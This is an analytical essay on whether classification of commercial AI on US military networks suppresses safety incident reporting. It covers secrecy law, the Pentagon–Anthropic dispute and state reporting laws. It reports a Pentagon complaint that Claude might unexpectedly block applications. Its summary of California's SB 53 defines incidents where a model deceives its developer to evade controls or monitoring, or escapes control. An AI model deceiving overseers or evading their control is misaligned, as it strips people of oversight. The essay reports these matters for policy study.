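# How secrecy around classified AI could suppress safety incident reporting

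## What classification restricts and where AI now runs under it

The United States Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, runs commercial AI models on classified networks. These networks hold information that the government has marked as harmful to national security if disclosed. Only authorised people may lawfully receive it. The models come from companies that also sell chatbots to the public, and military staff use the models to sort and summarise intelligence, among other work.

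When a public chatbot misbehaves, customers, journalists and academic researchers can see the failure and share what they find. They cannot see into a classified network, and a user there who described a fault to them could lose a job or security clearance. Classified work has its own supervisors, auditors and investigators, who can see things that journalists cannot, so AI failures on these networks may still be reported and corrected. Whether secrecy suppresses safety incident reporting on balance is therefore an open question. The answer depends first on what the secrecy rules forbid and on who runs which models under them.

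### How classification works

Most American government secrecy is based on an executive order, a directive from the president to executive agencies. Barack Obama signed the current one, *Executive Order 13526*, in 2009, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees it. The order sets three levels based on the harm officials expect from unauthorised disclosure: Confidential for "damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe that damage, and the information must fall into one of eight categories. One category covers military plans and weapons systems. Another covers the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems that bear on national security, which could easily include an account of how a military AI model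 fails.

Only designated officials may make this first decision. The Pentagon has hundreds of them, according to an official notice that DefenseScoop described in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Everyone else who quotes or summarises classified material must carry its markings over to the new document. If an analyst puts a question containing secret details to a model and gets a dangerously wrong answer, an incident report that reproduces the exchange is itself secret, even though nobody judged the fault to be secret. The order eases this somewhat, because writers must mark which portions of a document are classified and should, where practicable, move the classified part to an annex so that the rest can be shared more widely, but someone still has to do that work.

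Classification also lasts a long time. Unless officials can name an earlier date, they mark information for declassification after ten years, or after as many as 25 if they think its sensitivity requires it. Companies replace commercial AI models within months, so a lesson released then would probably describe a system that nobody still runs.

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a given level. To see a specific item, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know under section 4.1 of Executive Order 13526. A need-to-know means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires the item for an authorised government function. An AI company's engineer with a Top Secret clearance is therefore not entitled to see what went wrong on a classified network unless an official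 agrees that the engineer's work requires it. Reports may also fail to reach other agencies, because the agency where the information originated may require its consent before anyone shares it. An agency head may disclose classified information to people who would not otherwise qualify in order to meet an imminent threat to life, but this exception would be little use for routine fault reports.

Some classified information is held in compartments, which only a named list of cleared people can access. One kind, the special access program, needs the approval of one of six senior officials, such as the secretary of defense, or of that official's principal deputy. Unless a statute requires the program, the official must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access rules would not protect it. The number of people with access has to stay "reasonably small".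 Even ISOO's access may be limited to its director if the agency head considers the program sensitive enough. Few people can therefore learn of a failure inside a compartment, and they may not include anyone who understands machine learning.

Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act uses the term Restricted Data for information about designing and making nuclear weapons and producing the material for them. This information is secret from the moment it is created, without any official having to classify it, and Executive Order 13526 leaves its regulation to the act. Comparisons between classified AI and the nuclear weapons plants have to account for the different legal basis of much of the plants' secrecy.

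### The rule against classifying to hide mistakes

Section 1.7 of the order bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". It also bars them from using secrecy to restrain competition or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. Federal energy regulations have a parallel ban for Restricted Data, under *Classification prohibitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, though the government may have revised the text since the edition cited here. Unlike Section 1.7, those regulations also prohibit officials from using the label to withhold information that bears solely on the physical environment or on public or worker health and safety.

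Executive Order 13526 remains in force. ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, named it as the source of the rules for national security classification in August 2026, when he announced new appeal procedures in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

The ban in section 1.7 may be of limited use for AI incidents because it depends on the official's purpose. An official who classifies an incident report because it reveals a weakness that an enemy could exploit has complied with the section, even if the report also embarrasses the agency. Many serious AI failures would both reveal such a weakness and embarrass the agency. Classifying a report in bad faith would violate the ban, but this is hard to prove for anyone who cannot read the file.

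Enforcement falls mostly to the agencies. Each appoints a senior official to run its classification programme and review samples of its decisions. ISOO can inspect agencies on site, take complaints from inside or outside government and report a violation to the head of the agency, who then decides how to respond. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal, and they apply to officials who classify wrongly as well as to people who leak. Breaking an executive order brings administrative sanctions but is not in itself a crime, according to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, whereas leaking can also lead to prosecution under other laws. The order gives nobody a right to enforce section 1.7 in court.

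People who already have access to a secret have a better way to contest its classification. Under the order, the government encourages and expects them to challenge markings they believe are wrong, may not retaliate against them for doing so, and must let them appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials whose rulings only the president can overturn. Outsiders can request a declassification review and appeal to the same panel. They can also file a public records request, but the law lets agencies withhold whatever is "in fact properly classified", a phrase quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*. These processes are too slow to be much help to someone who wants to warn others about a fault in software they are using this week. ISOO put the panel's backlog in August 2026 at over 1,200 appeals, more than half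 of which were there because an agency had missed its deadlines.

Deliberate concealment may be a smaller problem than honest over-classification. In the notice that DefenseScoop described, the Pentagon conceded high error rates and frequent over-classification, and in October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo that wrong classifications were trapping vital data in "stovepipes". His remedy is a pilot of an AI tool that would eventually serve as the department's single reference for original classification decisions. An overcautious marking made in good faith keeps an incident report from its readers as effectively as a dishonest one, and section 1.7 does not guarantee that it will be corrected.

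### Safety incidents and the people who might need to hear of them

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or behaves in a way that could have caused it, against the intentions of those responsible for the system. A near miss is a safety incident that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a model that summarises intercepted messages might attribute a threat to the wrong person. If an analyst checks the summary against the original and corrects it, that is a near miss. If the summary goes up the chain of command and someone acts on it, the same error has done harm. Near misses are valuable because they expose a fault before it does harm, but they can easily go unreported because nobody has to explain an error that had no consequences.

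The definition excludes uses that the operators intended, even if critics object to them, because these are not failures of the AI. An officer who deliberately used a model against the wrong people, for example, would be misusing a system that worked. Such cases still matter, and people may report them through some of the same channels.

Seven kinds of people or institutions might have a use for an incident report, and classification treats them very differently.

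| Who | What they could do with the report | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The operator (the unit using the model) | Distrust the output, or switch the system off | Little, though colleagues may lack access to the same compartment |
| The developer | Find the cause in the model and fix it for every customer | It needs cleared staff, and an official must agree that they need to know |
| The agency's safety office | Look for patterns and change the rules for use | Need-to-know, and sometimes admission to a compartment |
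| An inspector general (a watchdog inside an agency who reports to its head and to Congress) | Investigate the incident and the agency's handling of it | Investigators must first learn that there is something to look for |
| Congress | Hold hearings, change the law or cut funds | Members need no clearance but depend on agencies to tell them; their staff need clearances |
| Other users | Avoid the same fault | Need-to-know, and sometimes the consent of the agency where the report originated |
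| The public | Judge the risk, and check civilian systems for the same fault | They may receive only unclassified or declassified information |

The developer and the public deserve more attention than they might get in a conventional weapons programme. A fault in a commercial language model may also be present in the versions that hospitals and banks use, whereas a fault in a fighter aircraft's radar mainly concerns the air force that flies it. The people best placed to repair the model work for the company that trained it.

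### Where commercial AI runs on classified networks

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and until early 2026 its model Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run in classified settings. Palantir, a defence software company, hosted it inside secure military networks. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and that it had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. If she was right, the most likely incident was Claude giving bad information to a person who then had to decide what to do with it.

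In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the prototypes the four companies agreed to build became the basis of the tools now on classified networks.

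Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, which then led to a dispute with the Pentagon. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and on 26 February Anthropic refused to accept the term, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court record, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk the next day and on 6 March ordered its products removed within 180 days. The Pentagon had relied on two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco found the designation under one of them unlawful in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*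 (2026).

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about permitted uses, and it reveals almost nothing about how often Claude failed or who learned of the failures. But a senior official did complain that Claude might unexpectedly block certain applications, as Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). A commander would see a refusal in the middle of an operation as a malfunction, perhaps a dangerous one, while the model's developer may think a safeguard worked. They might file different reports, or disagree about whether there was anything to report.

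OpenAI stepped in at once with its own agreement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and extended on 2 March, describes a cloud-only deployment with safety software that OpenAI operates and updates, and with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. OpenAI wrote that this design would let it verify independently that nobody crossed its limits on use. That commitment concerns misuse and leaves open whether the company would learn of an ordinary malfunction. By then xAI also had a deal to put its model Grok on the classified cloud, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

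On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon expanded its group of AI suppliers by signing agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and a start-up called Reflection. The agreements cover IL6 and IL7, labels for the Pentagon computing environments that hold secret and more highly classified data. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) describes both as stopping at the Secret level, but there would then be little reason to have two labels. In June the president issued a memo pressing national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with its makers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

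Less is public about which models are actually in use than about which companies have agreements. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. He also said that users of Maven, Palantir's military data platform, were now working with ChatGPT and Grok. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, about two months later than planned because so many systems had it built in, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article relaying a BBC report. So in late 2026, OpenAI and xAI are the developers whose models officials have publicly said are in classified use. Several more companies have permission, and the Pentagon no longer uses Anthropic's models. The contracts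 might show more, but by September the only one for classified networks that the government had released to Biddle was OpenAI's, among more than 400 pages of often heavily redacted paperwork.

GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon says more than 1.3 million of its personnel have used, by contrast handles unclassified work, and ChatGPT joined it only on 31 August, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Someone who finds a fault there faces fewer of the barriers described above.

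On Maven, one company builds the platform, another trains the model and a military unit relies on both, so a fault report may have to cross two corporate boundaries as well as the classified one. Users may never report much of what they know about a model's faults. Scientific American noted that people who had worked with Claude for months had learned by trial and error which answers needed a second look. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made new ones.

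Secrecy could keep people from noticing incidents, from reporting them, and from learning from the reports, and evidence about one of these problems is a poor guide to the others. Incidents can be hard to notice because a wrong summary can look just like a right one, and fewer people on a classified network are in a position to check. What is known about how the Pentagon tests and monitors its models bears on this problem. People who do notice an incident may keep quiet because no law requires a report, because nobody they know has the right clearance, or because they saw what happened to the last person who spoke up. The evidence on reporting comes from the text of reporting laws and the treatment of people who have used official channels for classified complaints. Judging whether anyone learns from reports requires a history long enough to show whether the same failure happened again. Classified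 use of commercial language models is about two years old and has no such history yet, but the nuclear weapons plants have decades of it.

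## Theory: why secrecy might reduce reporting, and why it might not

The weapons plants' record is so long that people can read almost any lesson into it unless they first work out how they expect secrecy to affect an incident report, and at which step. On a classified network, someone must notice the incident, recognise it as a safety matter and report it within the unit. Someone must then pass the report to the developer, who can repair the model, and to an overseer such as an inspector general, who can ask why the failure happened. Finally, an official may release a version to the public. Organisations that keep no secrets also lose reports at all of these steps, so the effect of classification is how much it increases or reduces those losses.

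### What secrecy changes at each step

Secrecy makes an incident harder to notice because fewer people see the system's output. Millions of people use public chatbots, and some will notice any common error. In a compartment of thirty people, the analyst who asked for a summary may be the only one who compares it with the original documents. Officers further up the chain may see only the summary, and the developer's engineers, who might recognize the problem at once, probably work elsewhere.

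A person who notices a wrong answer still has to see it as worth reporting. In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), the psychologist James Reason described Swedish research in which a new scheme for reporting workplace incidents brought more suggestions from staff but no significant fall in accidents. When staff in a follow-up study were trained to recognise incidents, the severity of injuries fell by 56%, although accidents were as frequent as before. Reason concluded that people need to be very clear about what counts as an incident. That is probably harder with a language model than on a factory floor, because users expect some wrong answers. People learn to recognise serious faults partly by hearing about those other people have found, and secrecy keeps users in one compartment from hearing about faults found in another.

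Many things discourage people from reporting a fault they have recognised. Reason listed the extra work, doubt that managers will act, a natural wish to forget the incident and, above all, distrust and fear of reprisals. Hudson, in *Drawing the Line*, a paper on civil aviation, added the fear of looking unprofessional and of bringing news that people in authority do not want. Classification adds a worry that most pilots and nurses do not have, which is breaking security rules by typing a secret report on the wrong system or showing it to the wrong colleague. An analyst who is unsure of those rules can avoid breaking them by saying nothing.

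Even a developer with cleared staff may never receive the report, because users may not think to contact the developer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. If military users behave the same way, they will report a fault in a model on Maven first to Palantir, which runs the platform, and the model's developer will hear of it only if someone at Palantir decides the model is to blame. A unit could send the developer a version of the report without the secret details, but its engineers may need those details to reproduce the fault. Something similar seems to have happened in 1988. According to the blog post *Secrecy and safety in complex technological systems*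 (2021), the crew of a space shuttle carrying a classified satellite could send down only low-quality encrypted images of damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles.

Overseers outside the unit often start investigating because of a tip, and secrecy removes many of the people who might supply one, such as reporters and angry customers. It also removes the pressure that follows publication. An agency that receives an alarming report about a classified system can set it aside with little risk to itself, because nobody outside knows to ask about it. That inaction may discourage later reports. James Reason thought that, apart from a lack of trust, few things stifle reporting more than the impression that nothing useful comes of it.

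Modest losses at each step add up quickly. An incident that reaches the public through an overseer goes through five steps: noticing, recognition, reporting within the unit, transfer to the overseer and release. The developer is on a separate branch. Suppose 80% of cases get through each step. This number and the others in the example are invented.

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.328, so about 33% arrive.

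Now suppose that secrecy cuts one of the steps to 20%.

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.082, so about 8% arrive.

The total is the same whichever step gets worse, but it matters a great deal which step is then fixed. Making the other four steps perfect would raise the total only to 20%, while restoring the damaged step to 80% would bring it back to 33%. The calculation assumes that a change at one step doesn't affect the others, which is too optimistic if people stop reporting when they see no result.

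Reporting systems can miss many cases even without secrecy. Marcum, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness*, cite estimates that the main federal survey of American workplace injuries misses 20% to 70% of cases when compared with workers' compensation records, which are themselves incomplete. Reporting on classified AI therefore has to be compared with the incomplete reporting that open systems actually achieve.

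### Why compartments can hide a pattern

Compartments create a further problem even if every user reports every fault to the unit. An odd answer can pass for a fluke until a second one of the same kind suggests a defect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fault appears on average once per 1,000 tasks and that ten compartments run 200 tasks each. If the faults occur independently at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing at least two is 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ), where λ is the expected number of faults.

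An office that could see all ten sets of records would be looking at 2,000 tasks, so λ = 2.

1 − e^(−2) × 3 = 1 − 0.1353 × 3 = 0.594, or about 59%.

A single compartment sees only 200 tasks, so λ = 0.2.

1 − e^(−0.2) × 1.2 = 1 − 0.81873 × 1.2 = 0.0175, or just under 2%.

The chance that at least one of the ten compartments sees two cases is one minus the chance that none of them does.

1 − (1 − 0.0175)^10 = 1 − 0.838 = 0.162, or about 16%.

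There is a 43% probability (59% minus 16%) that the government as a whole holds two or more examples of the fault while the people in each compartment that has one think it is the only example.

Lost reports make this worse. If only 33% of faults reach the central office and losses are random, λ falls from 2 to about 0.66, and the chance that the office sees at least two cases drops from 59% to 14%. If only 8% reach it, the chance is about 1%.

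The example exaggerates the harm from compartments in some situations. If one kind of document triggers the fault and only one compartment handles such documents, the cases will cluster there and its staff can spot the pattern on their own. If a fault appears once in fifty tasks, each compartment would see four cases on average, and staff in nearly all of them would notice. Compartments hide a fault most effectively when it is rare and evenly spread across them.

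### Opaque models in secret settings

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI makes secret government activity even harder to oversee. Her Just Security essay *The Double Black Box*, which preceded her 2025 book of the same name, describes two layers of obscurity. National security agencies work in secret, so outsiders struggle to learn what they did and why. The agencies now also use AI systems whose workings even their programmers generally cannot follow, so officials may not fully understand their own decisions. She adds that secrecy can encourage "sloppiness, group think, and other confounding habits" in well-intentioned officials.

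Deeks is mainly concerned with whether the government acts lawfully and effectively and can justify what it does, but her argument also applies to incident reports. Researchers outside government cope with opaque models by trying them on many inputs and comparing results. Secrecy restricts that comparison, so an opaque model is harder to check inside a classified compartment than in public. In an interview, *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), she agreed that the problem affects insiders too, because need-to-know rules give each official a different, partial view. Her interviewer, Alan Rozenshtein, recalled that when he worked in government, he had no idea what was happening two feet in front of him.

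The consequences are probably worst when information has to pass to an overseer. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Patel (2025) points out that legislators may not know why an AI-powered weapon failed or whether intelligence officers used AI to write a key report, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks said in a lecture that Congress also relies on the executive for its information, according to the summary in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026).

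Rozenshtein objected that people also give false explanations of their own decisions, often without realising it. Deeks replied that Congress can keep questioning a cabinet secretary until the answers make sense, which would be harder with a machine, and that a model's account of its reasoning may be made up. She accepts that better methods for explaining models would help, but expects much of the problem to remain. She is surely right about incident reporting, because even a perfectly understood fault still has to be reported to someone with the right clearance.

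Deeks has more faith than Patel in technology companies as a check on the government. Patel thought companies were unlikely to restrain agencies they were urging to buy AI. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms in February 2026 suggests she was too pessimistic about at least one company. But the Pentagon then removed Anthropic's products, and other suppliers may have concluded that being a difficult contractor is unwise. If so, a developer that does learn of a fault may hesitate to pursue it.

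### Secrecy as a form of regulation

The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which the US Congress set up in the 1990s under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, similarly described secrecy as a form of government regulation in its unanimous 1997 report. The government publishes ordinary regulations because they tell citizens how to behave, and people who object can challenge them in court. Secrecy instead regulates what citizens may know, and, as Moynihan wrote in his *Chairman's Foreword*, "the citizen is not told what may not be known". He told senators in *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (1997) that secrecy could do far more damage if it malfunctioned.

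The comparison explains why bad secrecy decisions tend to last. A factory owner harmed by a foolish rule will complain about it, but a hospital that uses the same model as an intelligence agency cannot complain that officials are withholding a fault report, because it does not know the report exists. People with access to the report can contest its classification, but they already have the information.

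Moynihan also described government as a market in which agencies hold on to secrets until they can trade them for something. His main example was VENONA, an Army project that broke the codes of Soviet spies in the 1940s. The Army shared the results with the FBI from 1948, but nobody told the CIA until 1952. Apparently nobody told President Truman either, though the project's official historians acknowledge that someone may have briefed him without his understanding its significance. Soviet intelligence had meanwhile learned of the project from its own agents. A report about a faulty AI model is less valuable than a broken code, so agencies may be more willing to share it, but they may also be more willing to hide it because it makes them look bad.

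Secrecy may also lead officials to discount public information. In 1960 a survey of a thousand Cubans found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro, and American agencies received the results. The following year the United States backed an invasion at the Bay of Pigs that was supposed to set off a revolt against him, but no revolt came. Moynihan suspected that officials would have given the survey more attention if it had been classified. This is only a guess about one episode, but military users of a commercial model could similarly discount fault reports from its civilian customers because the reports aren't classified.

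### Losing reports without classifying anything

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that an organisation can keep information from its overseers without anyone intending to. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she used the term structural secrecy for the way an organisation's structure, and its relations with its regulators, "impedes knowledge and understanding of activities in the workplace". Specialists use language that other departments do not understand, summaries leave information out, and rules requiring people to circulate everything produce more paper than anyone reads.

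Her main case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers had warned against launching below 53°F because cold could weaken the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets, and that it was 36°F at liftoff. Boosters had come back damaged from some earlier flights, but most flights had no such damage. When it did appear, the engineers found a local cause, fixed it and judged the remaining risk acceptable. They treated each case as separate, as happens with the compartments in the example above, even though they had all the records.

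NASA guarded against this with a formal review before each launch, in which people from outside the engineering group challenged its analysis. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers could challenge only what the group showed them. Vaughan concluded that the managers accused of hiding the problem had followed NASA's rules. In *System Effects*, Vaughan found the same pattern behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after foam had broken off during launches for years. Everyone at NASA knew about the foam. The internal safety office could not run its own tests and relied on the organisation it was checking for funding, while an independent outside panel inspected too rarely to catch what the engineers did not flag.

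Vaughan's work supports the case against secrecy up to a point. Need-to-know turns the barriers she describes into rules and stops a curious outsider from getting around them by asking. But NASA lost two shuttles to problems that were known throughout the agency, so wider access to reports would not have been enough. *NASA Revisited* recounts that during Columbia's last flight, engineers who had seen the foam strike asked for images from military satellites, and managers turned them down. The engineers had noticed and reported the problem, but the managers did not act on the report. An investigator who finds a neglected warning in a classified programme should therefore not assume that classification caused the neglect.

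Self-interest can have the same effect. *Limits of safety*, a conference paper on the organisations that manage nuclear weapons, argues that their members' "parochial interests" limit what the organisations learn from accidents and near-accidents.

### How secrecy could make people more candid

Fear of public exposure is much of why people don't report incidents, and secrecy removes most of that exposure. A cleared analyst can describe a model's mistake without expecting to read about it in a newspaper or hear the report quoted in court. When courts or other bodies have threatened to expose contributors to confidential safety systems, reporting has dropped sharply or stopped altogether, according to an article in PSQH, a patient safety magazine.

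Companies have more to lose from reporting failures than individuals do. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, notes that concerns about exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and Wei and Heim warn that competition may keep developers from volunteering information. A developer whose model fails in a hospital may face lawsuits, and its rivals may use the failure in their marketing. If the model fails on a classified network, the developer can discuss the failure frankly with its customer, and nobody else has to know. Wei and Heim also observe that regulators sometimes avoid asking for incident reports that might reflect badly on them. An agency has less reason to avoid such reports if its failures stay out of the news.

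Fear of exposure also affects what people write down. Moynihan quoted a deputy secretary of state who told a Senate committee that officials keep some sensitive deliberations off paper because whatever they write is more likely to come out. On this view, stronger secrecy should produce fuller records. But the example also weakens that argument, because these officials could classify their papers and still did not trust the system enough to write the deliberations down.

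Defenders of secrecy can also argue that public release has little to do with safety. Wei and Heim distinguish learning from incidents, which requires candour, from holding people to account for them, which may require penalties, and they find that systems rarely do both because the two goals need opposing designs. The people who most need to learn from a military AI failure are its operators, its developer and the agency, and all of them could hold clearances. The unit that relies on the model also has a strong reason to report faults, since its own members may die if a summary is wrong. Leaving classified incidents out of public databases would matter less than it might seem, because those databases contain only what the press has covered or volunteers have submitted, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, while developers and deployers can collect much fuller data.

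This argument may well be right about companies. For individuals, it relies on experience with confidential reporting, which works differently from classification. (Confidential, the lowest level of classification, is unrelated.) *Confidential reporting* describes systems in aviation and medicine in which a person gives safety information to a body that is independent of management and keeps the person's identity to itself. NASA's aviation scheme removes names, dates and flight numbers, then circulates the lessons widely. Classification restricts the lessons and does not hide the reporter's name. The reporter's commander may know who wrote the report, and in a small compartment colleagues could guess the author of an unsigned one.

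Classification protects a reporter from outsiders, but people often fear their boss. The PSQH article lists immediate superiors first among those whose retribution deters reports. Reason found that successful schemes offer protection from discipline, confidentiality, a separation between those who collect reports and those who punish, quick feedback and an easy form. Classification provides none of these inside the unit, and makes feedback and ease of reporting harder to achieve. An agency could still build a confidential system on a classified network, with cleared staff who are independent of the chain of command, but any gain in candour would then come mostly from the confidentiality.

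### What each argument predicts

Both arguments could be correct about different steps. Suppose fear of publicity limits reporting within an open unit to 20%, and secrecy raises it to 80% but cuts the transfer to an overseer from 80% to 20%. If the other three steps are each at 80%, about 8% of incidents reach the public either way. These numbers are also invented, but they show how secrecy could greatly help at one step and greatly harm another without changing the total. The unit would still be better off with secrecy, because it would hear of four times as many faults.

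The two arguments do lead to different expectations about what an investigator with enough access would find.

| What to look at | If secrecy mainly suppresses reports | If secrecy mainly encourages candour |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses reported per 1,000 tasks, compared with open use of the same model | Fewer | More |
| The mix of reports | Mostly harm too obvious to ignore | Many near misses and admissions of error |
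| Old files, once opened | Gaps where witnesses remember incidents | Frank reports, perhaps unread elsewhere |
| A leak that makes publicity more likely | More reports, as outsiders start asking | Fewer reports, as people grow cautious |
| The same fault in separate compartments | Recurs, because few people report it | Recurs only if nobody passes the reports on |

The number of reports is nearly useless by itself as a measure of underreporting. Eight reports could mean that staff reported 8% of 100 incidents or 80% of ten. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate count of incidents, from system logs or from physical traces such as contaminated soil. A wrong AI summary that nobody checked leaves no such physical traces.

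In both arguments, whoever sees the fault chooses whether to report it. A legal duty to report could change that choice for people who would otherwise stay silent, provided the law covers classified systems and names someone cleared to receive the report.

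## Legal texts: what incident reporting laws require of classified AI

Three American states have passed laws requiring AI developers to report certain failures to the government. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. None explicitly exempts classified systems, so in principle a developer could have to tell a state office about a failure on a Pentagon network. But the laws' definitions, federal secrecy rules and, in California, the terms of federal contracts remove almost all of that duty.

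### What California counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents", which come in four kinds:

- **Compromised weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), changes them or steals them, and a person is injured or dies as a result.
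- **Catastrophic harm.** A "catastrophic risk", as the law defines it, comes true.
- **Loss of control.** A loss of control of the model injures or kills someone. The law does not define "loss of control".
- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

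A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

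These definitions leave out most of what is likely to go wrong on a classified network. Suppose a model wrongly summarises some intercepted messages, an officer believes the summary and orders a strike, and 60 civilians die. The deaths exceed the law's threshold, but a person made the decision and nobody lost control of the model, so California probably requires no report. It also would not require one from the developer of a hospital chatbot that gave a doctor fatally bad advice, so secrecy does not cause this gap. Near misses also fall outside the law, except for deception, which counts even if it does no harm.

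A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller developers have the same duty, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

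### How SB 53 treats national security

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government." The exclusion therefore affects only the two kinds of incident that depend on that definition, catastrophic harm and deception. If a model escaped its operators' control on a classified network and injured a single soldier, the developer would apparently still have to report the incident.

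SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. No clause extends this permission to incident reports, even for classified incidents, perhaps because those reports go to the state in confidence.

The public cannot obtain the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The California Legislature explained that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise national security or that federal law prohibits the office from releasing.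 The office can forward individual reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must "strongly consider" national security when it does.

The most important provision for classified AI may be section 5(d), under which SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the contract only forbids the developer to disclose classified information, the developer could probably comply with both the contract and SB 53 by sending the state an unclassified report. If the contract forbids the developer to tell anyone outside the federal government about any malfunction, it directly conflicts with the state's reporting requirement, which then does not apply. An agency can therefore cancel the reporting duty by choosing such terms, and outsiders may never learn that it has, because so few of these contracts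 are public.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally quite different from SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same four kinds of incident as California's SB 53 and has the same exclusion for lawful federal activity. So does Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The three laws differ mainly in their deadlines, who receives the reports, and what happens when a federal contract conflicts with their requirements.

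| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the attorney general |
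| Gives way to a conflicting federal contract | Yes | No such clause | No such clause |
| First annual summary due | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

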